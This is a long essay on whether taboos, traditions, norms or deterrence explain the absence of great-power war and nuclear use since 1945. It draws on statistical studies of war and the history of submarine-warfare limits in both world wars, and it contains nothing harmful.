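# Taboos against unrestrained great-power war: how they restrain states, how they break, and whether they last

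## The claim that taboos hold back great powers

Great powers have not fought an all-out war with one another since 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. A great power is a state that can fight any other state on roughly equal terms. Today the United States and China qualify, and on most counts Russia does too. Historians call the period since 1945 the long peace, and they disagree about why it has lasted. Many credit deterrence, which is restraint out of fear of retaliation. Others think fear explains only part of the record and that taboos also hold great powers back, because governments and their people have come to regard some acts of war as simply not to be done.

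In its strongest form, the claim is that leaders refrain from total war partly because they and their societies find it unthinkable, so they never get as far as weighing the likely gains and losses. It also holds that this restraint could lapse, because it rests on attitudes and on the memory of what total war was like, and attitudes can change without any government withdrawing from a treaty or building a missile.

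Total war is war in which a state commits its whole society and accepts few limits on targets or weapons. Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon official quoted by geopolitic.ro (2025), called today's wars "increasingly whole-of-society phenomena". That covers only the first part of the definition, because a state can mobilise everyone and still spare the enemy's cities. Karlin argues from deterrence that the best way to avoid a total war is to prepare to fight one. If deterrence is enough to explain the long peace, the explanation doesn't need a taboo.

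### Going to war, and fighting one

One restraint applies to the decision to fight another great power at all, and a separate one applies to which weapons a state uses and whom it targets once the fighting has begun. International lawyers make the same distinction between *jus ad bellum*, the law on resorting to war, and *jus in bello*, the law on conduct within it.

The political scientist John Mueller made a well-known case for the restraint on going to war in *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989). He argued that major war, meaning war among developed countries, was disappearing as duelling and slavery had. People gave up both because they came to find them repugnant, even though both still worked. Until 1914, much of the developed world thought of war as glorious, manly and even beautiful; the First World War won the small peace movement an audience. By the 1980s, he argued, war between France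 and Germany had become "subrationally unthinkable", meaning that neither government considered it, even to reject it.

France and Germany are the easy case because they are allies. American and Chinese planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, so their governments clearly do consider the possibility of war. A defender of the taboo has to make a weaker claim about them, that leaders can imagine the war and are repelled by it. Mueller himself allowed that major war remained physically possible, and that an aggressive leader might start one after concluding that crises need not escalate. He also gave nuclear weapons almost no credit for the peace, so he disagreed with nearly everyone who explains it by deterrence.

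Limits on the means of war are much older than the long peace. Herzog (2026), in *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, traces them back to a church council of 1139 that forbade the use of crossbows against Christians, and names the nuclear taboo as the most prominent modern example. The standard definition of that taboo comes from the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, whose *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005) describes it as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo consists in what people believe about non-use, not in non-use itself. Such a limit works best when both sides can see where it lies. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* points out that a line between nuclear and other weapons gives combatants a stopping place that each knows the other recognises. Strategists call such a line a firebreak, and it can be useful even to combatants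 who have no moral feeling about the bomb.

Either restraint can hold without the other. Great powers might fight an appalling conventional war without breaking the nuclear taboo, or stay at peace for another fifty years while fully intending to use whatever weapons they have if the peace fails. The restraints may even work against each other. If fear of nuclear escalation keeps the peace, then a firmer taboo on nuclear use makes a conventional war look safer to start. So evidence that publics recoil from using nuclear weapons shows little about whether they would recoil from war, and vice versa.

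### One strike and four reasons to refrain

A norm is a shared standard of what states ought or ought not to do. A taboo is a strong norm against treating an act as an ordinary option, whatever its advantages. A tradition is a settled practice. The tradition of non-use is the unbroken record since 1945 of not using nuclear weapons in war, and leaders may value it for its own sake even if they have no moral objection to the weapons. Norms, taboos, traditions and deterrence are four possible reasons for a leader to hold back. They are hard to distinguish from the outside because the resulting restraint looks the same, but a case in which retaliation is out of the question can separate them.

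Suppose a nuclear-armed country is at war with a state that has no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. The enemy's command bunker is deep under a desert, and conventional bombs have failed to reach it. An adviser proposes that the country's leader use one small nuclear warhead.

Deterrence gives this leader almost no reason to refuse. Goddard and Larkin (2025), in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, split deterrence into cost (how much damage retaliation would do) and credibility (how likely the other side is to carry it out). Both are close to zero here, so a leader restrained only by deterrence approves the strike. Some writers stretch the term to include "self-deterrence", the worry that a strike now would invite other states to use nuclear weapons later, but that worry is about precedent and fits better under tradition.

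A leader who cares about the tradition considers that a strike on the desert bunker would end eighty-one years without nuclear use, infuriate other governments, and give the next nuclear state an excuse to do the same. The leader is still weighing gains against losses, and would order the strike for a large enough prize. The political scientist T. V. Paul defends roughly this account in *Taboo or tradition?* (2010). He argues that nuclear weapons are so horrifying that using them damages the user's reputation. This prospect partly restrains nuclear states, but they can abandon the tradition if circumstances press them hard enough.

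The relevant norm forbids killing civilians. A leader who takes it seriously asks how many civilians live near the bunker. If none do, the norm gives the leader little reason not to strike. This leader cares that the warhead is nuclear only because of the people it would kill.

Under a taboo, the leader never asks for a casualty estimate, or the adviser never proposes the attack. This is true even if the attack would use a low-yield nuclear weapon on empty desert.

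Each reason therefore responds differently when the details of the case change.

| What restrains the leader | The target gains a nuclear-armed protector | The strike would kill no civilians | Another state has just used a nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Restraint appears where there was none | No change | No change, unless retaliation now looks likelier |
| Tradition of non-use | Little change | Little change, since the strike would still break the record | Most of the restraint goes |
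| Norm against killing civilians | No change | Most of the restraint goes | Weaker, if states kept the norm only in exchange for others keeping it |
| Taboo | No change | No change | Depends on how other states respond |

No real leader fits a single row, and the rows for taboo and tradition are hard to keep separate. A cynical president who feels nothing about nuclear weapons may still refuse to use them for fear of public disgust. The president is protecting a reputation, but it is at risk only because other people feel that disgust, so a taboo held by the public can restrain a leader who does not share it. A reviewer of Paul's *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* credits him with showing that decision-makers worry far more about antagonising other states than about breaking a moral taboo. Even if that is true of every leader he studied, it does not explain why those other states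 would be antagonised.

Paul also objects that real taboos forbid even talk of breaking them, while nuclear states keep plans for nuclear use and have discussed it in several crises. Tannenwald replies that prohibitions rarely begin as absolutes. They narrow the acceptable exceptions, and officials were already calling this one a "taboo" in the early 1950s. By Paul's strict test, there is no nuclear taboo. It seems more useful to treat the taboo as a matter of degree and ask how bad a leader's situation has to become before nuclear use is open for discussion.

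Non-use alone does not settle this, because it is consistent with every row of the table. The informative cases are those like the desert bunker. Nuclear states have repeatedly refrained from using nuclear weapons against opponents that had none, despite, as Paul notes, some temptation to do so. That record is evidence against deterrence as the whole explanation, but it does not help us choose among the other three. To do that, we need to know what leaders said to each other when they decided against using the weapons.

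### What "temporary" could mean

People who call the restraint temporary can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

The most common meaning is that restraint fades as memory fades. People who lived through total war, or saw the photographs from Hiroshima when they were new, die and leave power to people who know it from books. If this is right, support for war and for nuclear use should rise from one generation to the next and drop after a vivid reminder, whereas the little long-run evidence available suggests that opposition grows as the events recede. In figures that Tannenwald cites, public approval of the 1945 bombings fell from 86 percent that year to slightly over 50 percent in 1994, while the share critical of them rose from about 19 to about 40 percent. She notes that declining racism towards the Japanese may account for part of the shift. People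 who disapprove of the 1945 bombings may also still support using nuclear weapons in a future war.

The dates of those polls are a bigger problem, because many people still remembered 1945 when they were taken. Someone aged twenty in August 1945 was sixty-nine in 1994 and would be about 101 today. The theory's main prediction is about the years since 1994. A single survey cannot test that prediction either, because it cannot show whether attitudes have changed. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found only a weak aversion to nuclear use among Americans, but this could mean that a strong aversion had faded or that it had never been strong. Mueller's comparison with duelling counts against the theory, since the practice has not come back even though hardly anyone alive has known a duellist.

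A second possibility is that the restraint holds in peacetime and then fails under the pressure of a major war. Peacetime opinion is almost worthless as evidence here, because the claim is about how people behave when they are losing. Evidence for it would be states that sincerely accepted a limit and then dropped it when defeat loomed or when the enemy broke it first. The best evidence against it would be a losing state that had the weapon available and no retaliation to fear, and still held back. No nuclear power has yet lost an all-out war to another, so the nuclear taboo has never been tested this way. The nearest evidence is from the world wars, when limits on submarines and on bombing cities broke down but the limit on gas largely held in the second war. Tannenwald concedes that nuclear use remains thinkable as a "last resort". A government would most expect to reach its last resort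 in a total war between great powers, so the restraint on weapons would be under the most pressure once the restraint on going to war had failed.

Technology could also overtake the restraint while everyone's attitudes stay as they were. A taboo attaches to a kind of act, and a new weapon can make it unclear which acts are of that kind. The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, has a yield of 300 kilotons and an estimated margin of error of 120 to 200 metres. The newer B61-12 bomb has settings from 0.3 to 50 kilotons and may land within five metres of its target. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with the older missiles and perhaps as few as 700 with precise, low-yield weapons. (They add that any nuclear weapon would still devastate a city.)

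Goddard and Larkin's predictions for such weapons match those for the desert case. A leader who observes a taboo ignores the improvement. A leader who cares about civilian deaths, or who mainly feared the scale of retaliation, may feel freer to use the weapons, while more believable threats could make the enemy more cautious. Goddard and Larkin also expect an argument over the norm itself, since campaigners condemn nuclear weapons as indiscriminate and advocates of precise ones can answer that theirs are not. If officials and publics began to judge weapons by their precision rather than by whether they are nuclear, that would be strong evidence that technology had undermined the taboo. Continued refusal of the smallest warhead as firmly as the largest would be evidence against that conclusion. Tannenwald (2018), in *How Strong Is the Nuclear Taboo Today?*, listed new arms races in nuclear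 and non-nuclear systems among the features of a more dangerous nuclear era.

For states competing over AI, much depends on which of these restraints is real. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that destabilising advances in AI could rupture the balance of power and raise the odds of great-power conflict. They fear that a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. A state that sees a rival approaching such a lead has a motive to attack preventively, before the rival becomes too strong. If only deterrence keeps the peace, the state behind refrains only while it expects punishment, and the state ahead refrains only until its lead makes it safe from retaliation. A taboo on great-power war would restrain both even after the balance had gone. But the state behind would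 then depend for its survival on the attitudes of the state ahead, and it would have to judge how long those attitudes are likely to last.

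## What the long peace between great powers shows

Eighty-one years without an all-out great-power war is the main evidence that attitudes to war have changed. But the record would look much the same if leaders had only feared retaliation, or if they had been lucky. To distinguish these explanations, it helps to ask whether peace has also held between states that do not fear one another, and how likely such a long gap would be by chance.

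### The case that war became disreputable

Mueller's comparison of war with duelling and slavery depends on a claim about timing. He argues that destruction alone cannot have discredited war, because earlier wars wiped out whole societies and people went on fighting, whereas an organised campaign against war was new. The first significant peace societies formed in 1815, after the Napoleonic Wars, and by 1914 they were noticeable but faintly ridiculous. Mueller's 1988 article *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* quotes Norman Angell, one of the movement's best-known writers, who recalled that people took its members for sandal-wearing cranks who lived on nuts.

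The First World War gave the antiwar movement an audience, yet a second world war began only twenty-one years later. Mueller replies that Hitler was almost the only person left in Europe willing to risk another total war, and that he met great reluctance inside Germany. Such willingness was fairly widespread in Japan, but Japan had barely felt the first war. This defence is plausible, but it weakens Mueller's case. If one determined leader can start a world war while some of his own generals warn against it, near-universal revulsion against war is not enough to prevent one.

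The psychologist Steven Pinker fits the same change into a much longer decline. *After the Hemoclysm* (Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel) summarises his book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) as reporting a fall in every form of violence he could analyse. For war, he relied on the decades since 1945 and on a "New Peace" after the Cold War. He wrote that a war killing 100 million people was extremely unlikely but not "astronomically unlikely", and his statistical critics later built on this concession.

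Mueller's best evidence is that countries such as Spain and Italy have stayed at peace with each other, which nuclear weapons do little to explain. Writing in 1988, he found almost no wars since 1945 among the 48 wealthiest countries; the exceptions were the Falklands War and the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia. He also points to the Netherlands and Sweden, which gave up competing with the great powers in the early eighteenth century, when each still had a larger army than Britain. But most of the 48 were allies of one superpower or the other, and many were democracies, which rarely fight each other. A taboo could explain their peace, but so could these ties. Their peace is also weak evidence about Washington and Moscow, which were neither friends nor fellow democracies.

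### What deterrence explains

The usual explanation for the peace between the superpowers is nuclear weapons. The political scientists Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz, whom Mueller quotes as opponents, put the probability of war between America and Russia at "practically nil" because of each side's military deployments and the fear of escalation to general nuclear war. On this view, victory over a nuclear-armed rival is worthless because the winner loses its cities too, and leaders can see this without any moral objection to war.

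Mueller objects that this explanation assumes there would have been a war without the bomb. He thinks the memory of 1939–45 would have been enough to prevent one. Both superpowers were broadly content with what they had after 1945, and Soviet doctrine emphasized subversion and revolution over invasion. Stalin also knew what American industry could do, having received 409,526 trucks and 1,966 locomotives from it during the war. Even if his army had overrun Western Europe, he would have faced years of attrition against an enemy whose factories he couldn't reach. Mueller compares nuclear and conventional world war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and from the fifth. The first is more frightening, but anyone who finds life minimally satisfying will avoid both.

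If Mueller is right, his argument weakens the case that nuclear deterrence kept the peace, but it gives little support to the idea that a taboo did. A Soviet leader who avoids war because he fears American tank production is still weighing costs. Mueller also stretches "deterrence" to cover every disincentive to war, including morality and economic loss, so his article can't show how much revulsion at war contributed to the peace.

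The years of American nuclear dominance are a better test, since the United States then had little or no nuclear retaliation to fear. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Spagat and colleagues cite, much of the American policy community thought a nuclear war winnable and even desirable. Some Americans openly proposed a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. General Omar Bradley and others called this "folly", because the Soviets would respond by invading Western Europe and start another long and bloody struggle like the last one. Bradley's side won by arguing from the consequences, which nobody would have needed to do under a strict taboo on great-power war. Within a few years of 1945 the restraint was real, but at least in Washington it looked much more like conventional deterrence than a taboo.

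Nuclear deterrence has a different weakness. It seems to limit wars more reliably than it prevents them. India and Pakistan fought a small war in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons, and clashed again in 2025. China had no nuclear weapons when it sent its army against the nuclear-armed United States in Korea. Mueller adds that opponents fought nuclear states in Vietnam, Afghanistan, Algeria and the Falklands because they did not expect escalation. No two nuclear-armed states have ever fought an all-out war, which is what both deterrence and a taboo on total war predict.

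### How surprising are eighty-one quiet years?

If the peace were partly luck, both explanations would have less to explain. Suppose that great-power wars begin at random, with the same chance every year. There were about two per century before the twentieth century, so a reasonable starting estimate is 2 percent a year. The chance of going 81 years without one would then be 0.98^81, or about 19 percent, which is lucky but not unusually so.

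If the yearly chance had fallen to 1 percent, the same run of peace would have a probability of about 44 percent. The record is therefore about 2.3 times as likely under the lower rate (44 percent against 19). Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 69 percent. This is weak evidence that the world has become safer, and it does not show what caused the change.

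Even that much evidence for a change depends on leaving out Korea. American and Chinese troops fought each other there from 1950 to 1953, and historians disagree about whether China was yet a great power. If it was, the record contains one year in which a great-power war began and 80 in which none did. If the yearly chance of such a war starting is *p*, the probability of that record is 81 × *p* × (1 − *p*)^80. That is 32 percent at the higher rate and 36 percent at the lower one, so the evidence almost vanishes. Counting from the 1953 armistice instead gives 73 quiet years and odds of 2.1 to 1, but starting just after a war guarantees a peaceful beginning.

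| Yearly chance of a great-power war | Probability of no war in 81 years | Probability of exactly one year with a new war |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 19 percent | 32 percent |
| 1 percent | 44 percent | 36 percent |
| 0.4 percent | 72 percent | 24 percent |

The last row uses an assumption made by Stephen Clare, a researcher on great-power conflict, who ran a similar calculation when the peace had lasted 77 years. He compared a "constant risk" hypothesis, at 2 percent a year, with a "durable peace" hypothesis, under which the risk had dropped by four-fifths. He gave constant risk a 65 percent probability before taking the 77 years of peace into account, and 35 percent afterwards. Weighting the two forecasts by the updated probabilities, he estimated a 45 percent chance of a great-power war before 2100. A more sceptical starting point raised the estimate to 55 percent, and a more optimistic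 one lowered it to 35 percent.

Clare describes the Korean War as the last war between competing great powers, yet his calculation counts no such war since 1945. If Korea is included and his other assumptions stay the same, the hypothesis of constant risk ends up with a probability of about 73 percent, and the chance of a war before 2100 rises to about 65 percent. Whether China counts as a great power in 1950 affects the result more than the whole range of starting points he considered.

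He also estimated an 8 percent chance of a war with at least twice the battle deaths of the Second World War, and about a 1 percent chance of one that ends in human extinction. These figures are much less reliable, since they assume that the historical pattern of war sizes holds for wars far larger than any ever fought. Five forecasters from the group Samotsvety estimated a 23.5 percent chance of great-power war and only a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, partly because killing everyone by war seems very hard.

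### What the statistics of war can detect

Great-power wars are too rare to show much by themselves, so statisticians have studied wars of all kinds. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested a model by the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, in which wars begin at random at a steady rate and their sizes follow a power law. Under a power law, the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^−α, so most wars are small and a very few are enormous. Clauset used the Correlates of War data, the standard list of interstate wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, which contains 95 wars from 1823 to 2003.

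*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) reports that the power-law exponent for war sizes, α, is about 1.53 for wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. When α is below 2, the average war size never settles, however many wars one observes, because a single new war can kill more people than all earlier wars combined. Long stretches of small wars are normal under this pattern and can easily look like progress.

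Clauset called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter of wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 10 large wars between 1914 and 1939, one every 2.7 years, and only 5 between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could produce such a lull, he kept the date of every war and repeatedly redrew its size at random from the whole record. The risk of a large war does not change over time in these simulated histories, yet about 62 percent of them contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one. He then extended the post-war pattern into the future and found it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant trend. His data end in 2003, so the trend could not become significant before about 2100.

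This result leaves open whether the rate of large wars fell after 1945, though people often take it as proof that nothing changed. A test that needs another century to detect a real fall would also have missed one that had already happened. Clauset says his results make a dramatic change unlikely but leave room for a moderate one. They also cover all wars between states worldwide. He suggests that Europe's growing peacefulness may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, leaving the global total unchanged. A taboo observed only among great powers could therefore exist without showing up in his figures. He told Nautilus that a model with information on who fought, where and why might need fewer years to detect a change.

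In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also found little sign of decline, using a measure more closely related to restraint. He divided the number of clashes in which both sides used force by the number of pairs of states that could realistically fight, giving more weight to neighbours and great powers. By this measure, the Cold War was more violent than any period since 1800 except the world wars, and the rate dropped only around the Cold War's end. He found no trend in how deadly wars were once they began.

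Other researchers have found a break in much the same data. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) used methods designed to find the year when a series changes, and identified 1950 as the best candidate. Nygård told Science Norway that wars after Korea had killed a quarter as many people as those before it, although his colleagues stressed that the date of the break was uncertain. Earlier work by members of the same group had pointed to 1965 and, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, led Pinker to reconsider his own dating.

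*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found changes in battle deaths around 1910 and 1950, and possibly in the 1830s and 1994. The changes around 1910 and 1950 could mean that the world became unusually peaceful after 1950, but they could equally mean that the forty years between them were unusually violent.

Some of the disagreement is about whether to divide battle deaths by population. Stijn van Weezel's *Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) finds that battle deaths probably declined after 1947, but only relative to world population. This rate is the right measure of how dangerous the world is to live in, but a poor measure of whether leaders have become more reluctant to fight, because it falls whenever population grows faster than the death toll, even if governments start wars as often as before.

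The most serious objection to Clauset and Braumoeller concerns their list of wars, which comes from Correlates of War. Before 1920, that data set counts a country as a state only if it had diplomatic missions of sufficient rank with Britain and France. Spagat and colleagues point out that, as a result, the list includes no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none involving China until 1884, so it omits both Opium Wars. This makes the nineteenth century look calmer than it was and hides any later decline. They reran the analysis with Project Mars, a newer data set of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, and found that the rate of new wars, including larger ones, fell sharply after 1950.

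This strengthens the statistical case for a real decline, though the data stop in 2011. It is weaker evidence for the taboo. Spagat and colleagues connect the change to what both sides learned in Korea, where first the communist states and then the Americans tried to take the other half of the peninsula and failed with terrible losses. Afterwards American strategists took the idea of limited war seriously. These lessons explain restraint as caution, which doesn't require a government to find unrestrained war repugnant.

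The newest figures, however, show an increase in conflicts between states. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts eight in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records begin in 1946. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counts six, twice as many as in 2024. American forces fought against Iran, and Russian forces against Ukraine, but no great power fought another. Only 13 of the 65 conflicts that Uppsala recorded with a state on at least one side reached 1,000 battle deaths.

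Mueller (2024), in *Rewind and Reconnoiter*, argued that Russia's failures in Ukraine had probably strengthened the belief that such wars are stupid. He may be right, but the war killed at least 94,700 people in 2025 alone. It also contradicts his older claim that Europe had largely left international war behind, although the narrower peace between great powers has lasted.

### The two long peaces before 1914

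The great powers also kept the peace for decades in the nineteenth century, and people at the time thought they knew why. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the leading European states avoided war with one another until the Crimean War, which began in 1853 and soon set Britain and France against Russia. Governments were exhausted by more than twenty years of fighting and feared that another war would bring revolution, so they settled many disputes by conference, under what became known as the Concert of Europe. By the 1840s British free traders such as Richard Cobden were arguing that commerce would make war obsolete. The Great Exhibition, held in London in 1851, celebrated that hope, but by 1854 Britain was at war with Russia.

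The second peace ran from the end of the Franco-Prussian War in 1871 to 1914. Its length, like that of the present peace, depends on which states count as great powers, since Russia fought Japan in 1904–05. Those who thought general war had become irrational had better arguments this time. Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, predicted in the 1890s that modern rifles and trenches would produce a stalemate, the strain of which would bring down the economies and then the governments of the states involved. Angell's *The Great Illusion* (1909) argued that trade and credit now bound countries so closely that even the victor in a European war would end up poorer.

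Bloch and Angell were largely right about the costs, but neither had persuaded the people who would decide whether to go to war. General staffs believed that attackers had the advantage and that the war would be short. The public also had little objection to war in principle. The historian Michael Howard, whom Mueller quotes, found that war was then "almost universally considered an acceptable" way of settling differences between states.

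Past success also misled governments. Crises over Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans between 1905 and 1913 had all ended without a general war, usually because one side backed down. After a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne in June 1914, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and many in Vienna and Berlin hoped that Russia would stand aside. Instead, Russia mobilised, and within a week Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain. Some German commanders also preferred to fight at once because they expected army reforms to make Russia too strong by 1917. Historians still dispute how much this preventive motive mattered.

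An observer in 1913, the year before the First World War began, who applied the earlier calculation to the previous 42 quiet years would have found odds of about 1.5 to 1 that the yearly risk had fallen from 2 percent to 1 percent. The present peace is nearly twice as long and gives odds of 2.3 to 1, but this is the same kind of evidence.

The outbreak of war in 1914 is a weaker precedent for the collapse of a taboo, because so few people then objected to war itself that governments had no such taboo to break. The expectation that failed was that governments would refrain because war had become too expensive, which is closer to deterrence than to a taboo.

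Nuclear weapons remove much of the weakness in Bloch's version of that argument. He had to persuade generals that a war they expected to win quickly would turn into a stalemate over months and years. A leader today can understand without any theory of trench warfare that a nuclear exchange could destroy the capital within an hour, and that winning the first battles would not prevent it. This large difference is the best reason to think that the peace since 1945 is sturdier than the one before 1914.

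However, it protects leaders only if they expect a war to escalate. Mueller observes that the governments that began both world wars thought they could avoid a long war of attrition. In the nuclear age, leaders could make a similar mistake by starting a conventional war on the assumption that the other side will be too frightened to escalate. Leaders in Washington and Beijing could each assume this about the other in a war over Taiwan. Nuclear weapons also do not remove the fear of falling behind that troubled German commanders in 1914. Even Mueller accepts that "desperate fears" of catastrophically losing an arms race might drive a great power towards war.

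## How limits on submarine warfare failed in both world wars

No taboo on war restrained governments in 1914, but they accepted limits on how to fight. One of the clearest protected the crews of merchant ships. Germany abandoned that limit in 1917, promised in the 1930s to respect it, and abandoned it again within months of the start of the next war. The United States went to war in 1917 mainly because German submarines were sinking merchant ships, yet it ordered the same kind of submarine campaign against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

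### A rule written for surface ships

A warship could sink an unarmed merchant ship only after ordering it to halt, searching it, and making sure that the crew was safe, according to *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026), a collection of German documents. A cruiser risked little by following this procedure, because its armour and guns protected it during the search.

A submarine had no armour and relied on staying hidden. To hail a ship it had to surface, where one well-aimed shell could sink it or the merchant captain could ram it. It also had no room for another ship's crew. The British made surfacing more dangerous with Q-ships, which looked like harmless merchantmen until a U-boat came close, then raised the British flag and opened fire with hidden guns. A U-boat commander who obeyed the rule and surfaced gave up surprise, his main advantage, and could not tell through his periscope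 whether the ship was a Q-ship.

### The war zone and the American threats

The Kaiser seems at first to have had a real aversion to killing passengers. Karl Helfferich, a German minister whose memoir Gay reprints, recalled a dinner in November 1914 at which a senior naval officer mentioned that a British liner had nearly struck a German mine. The Kaiser thanked God that it had missed and told his startled guests, "We do not wage war against women and children." Helfferich may have embellished the story, since he wrote it after the war and had opposed the 1917 decision to resume unrestricted submarine warfare.

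On 4 February 1915, the German Admiralty (1915) declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone. From 18 February, German forces would destroy every enemy merchant ship there, even if they could not avoid endangering the people on board. Neutral ships might be attacked by mistake, because Britain had told its own ships to fly neutral flags. According to Helfferich, the Kaiser and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, agreed only because the navy had orders to spare any ship it could recognise as neutral.

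Germany defended the zone as a reprisal, an otherwise forbidden act justified as a response to the enemy's violation. Britain was blocking more than weapons from reaching Germany. Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* cites a German Health Office figure of 730,000 deaths from the blockade over the whole war.

The United States proposed a compromise to both sides on 22 February. Submarines would only stop and search merchant ships, British ships would stop using neutral flags, and Britain would let food through to German civilians. Germany accepted on 28 February but also asked for raw materials. Britain refused in March, saying that Germany had not accepted a further proposal about mines. The rule might have survived on these terms, because each side would have gained something in return for its restraint.

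On 7 May a U-boat torpedoed the British liner *Lusitania* without warning and killed nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them Americans. Germany pointed out that the ship carried ammunition. It also claimed that the ship was armed, which Washington denied. The American government insisted that a submarine was justified in endangering the people on a merchant ship only if the ship resisted or kept trying to escape. In July it warned that it would treat another such attack as "deliberately unfriendly".

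Germany backed down in stages. After a U-boat torpedoed the French ferry *Sussex* in March 1916, President Woodrow Wilson threatened to break off diplomatic relations. In May Germany promised that its submarines would give warning and save lives when sinking merchant ships, unless the ships resisted or fled. It reserved the right to reconsider if Washington failed to make Britain obey international law too. Alfred von Tirpitz, navy minister until March 1916, argued in *Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz on the German Naval Blockade of Britain* (1919) that the declaration of 1915 was somewhat premature, but that Germany should have stuck to it once it was made.

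### The arithmetic of January 1917

The Sussex pledge held for about nine months. On 22 December 1916, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the Admiralty Staff, claimed in a memorandum to the army command that unrestricted submarine warfare would force Britain to ask for peace within five months. Holtzendorff (1916) estimated that 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, about 3 million of it neutral, and compared how far U-boats could reduce that total with and without the pledge's restrictions.

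| Over five months | Keeping the rule | Dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| Ships sunk | 5 × 400,000 = 2.0 million tons | 5 × 600,000 = 3.0 million tons |
| Neutral ships frightened away | None counted | Two-fifths of 3 million = 1.2 million tons |
| Share of Britain's supply shipping lost | About 18 percent | About 39 percent |

Holtzendorff expected much of the campaign's effect to come from breaking the rule. He calculated that dropping it would add 2.2 million tons to the shipping loss, more than half of it from ships frightened away. He wanted the campaign to begin the moment Germany announced it, so that neutral governments would have no time to prepare, and he called panic an "absolutely essential prerequisite of success".

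He wanted Britain to give in by 1 August 1917, before the next harvest, because harvests had been poor around the world. He accepted that the campaign would probably cause a break with the United States, but thought there were too few ships for American troops to cross in any numbers. Otherwise, he wrote, he saw only mutual exhaustion, which would be fatal for Germany.

Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg and General Erich Ludendorff, who ran the army, supported him. Bethmann Hollweg had resisted the campaign, and Helfferich had attacked the navy's statistics three times since August. Herwig observes that even the bitterest opponents argued on the navy's terms, about tonnage, coal and wheat. Moral objections played little part, although the Kaiser had voiced one at dinner two years earlier.

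On 8 January the military leaders agreed among themselves to have the chancellor replaced if he refused. He gave way at Pless the next day. A committee of the German parliament later found that everyone present had understood the decision meant war with America. It also concluded that Wilson's attempt to mediate had offered a real chance of peace talks. One of its seven members dissented, and the majority admitted that the choice looked simpler in 1920 than it had at the time.

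Germany began unrestricted sinking on 1 February, and the United States declared war on 6 April. The German navy's forecast of sinkings was very accurate. By Herwig's figures, U-boats sank an average of 629,862 tons a month for the first four months and 506,069 for the next two. In April the head of the Royal Navy, Admiral John Jellicoe, told an American colleague that the Germans would win unless Britain could stop the losses.

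Holtzendorff misjudged what lost tonnage would do to Britain, which did not ask for peace. His experts thought the British too undisciplined for rationing and too dependent on wheat to find a substitute. But the government introduced mild rationing, mixed other flours into bread (which saved about thirteen weeks' supply of wheat flour) and made farmers plough up grassland. It also gave grain priority over other cargoes, and four ships could carry a day's supply. Holtzendorff had dismissed convoys as easy targets, but U-boats sank only 393 of the some 95,000 ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoy. Too few neutral ships stayed away to force Britain to seek peace.

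Germany also had too few submarines. It began the campaign with 111, of which about 32 were on patrol around Britain at any one time. A 1914 naval study had estimated that it would need at least 222. By the summer of 1918, American soldiers were landing in France at a rate of 10,000 a day.

Germany's leaders were also wrong to think they had reached their last resort. The Tsar abdicated six weeks after the campaign began, and Russia was out of the war within a year. If Germany had waited, it might have faced one fewer great power on land without adding the United States to its enemies. Even if leaders would break a taboo only as a last resort, they may decide too early that they have reached that point.

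### A rule restored on paper

After the war, Britain tried to have submarines abolished, but France and other states with smaller surface fleets wanted to keep them, so the powers settled for restating the old rule. A 1922 treaty on the subject never came into force. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 included the rule, and a protocol of 6 November 1936 opened it to every state. According to Papers Past's *Protocol Signed*, a newspaper report of the ceremony, no warship could sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. The text expressly applied this to submarines.

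The rules had broad support, including from states they would barely affect. The UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* shows that landlocked Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia all joined in 1937. The First Lord of the Admiralty reported to the UK Parliament (1935) that Germany had told Britain that year it would observe the rules whether or not other powers did. But nobody had solved the problem that submarines were vulnerable on the surface. Hyman Rickover, then an American naval lieutenant and later the head of the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, wrote in 1935 that the rules were impractical and that navies would have to abandon them whatever the treaties required. A Naval Submarine League review calls his essay one of the few public discussions of a question that senior officers were debating quietly.

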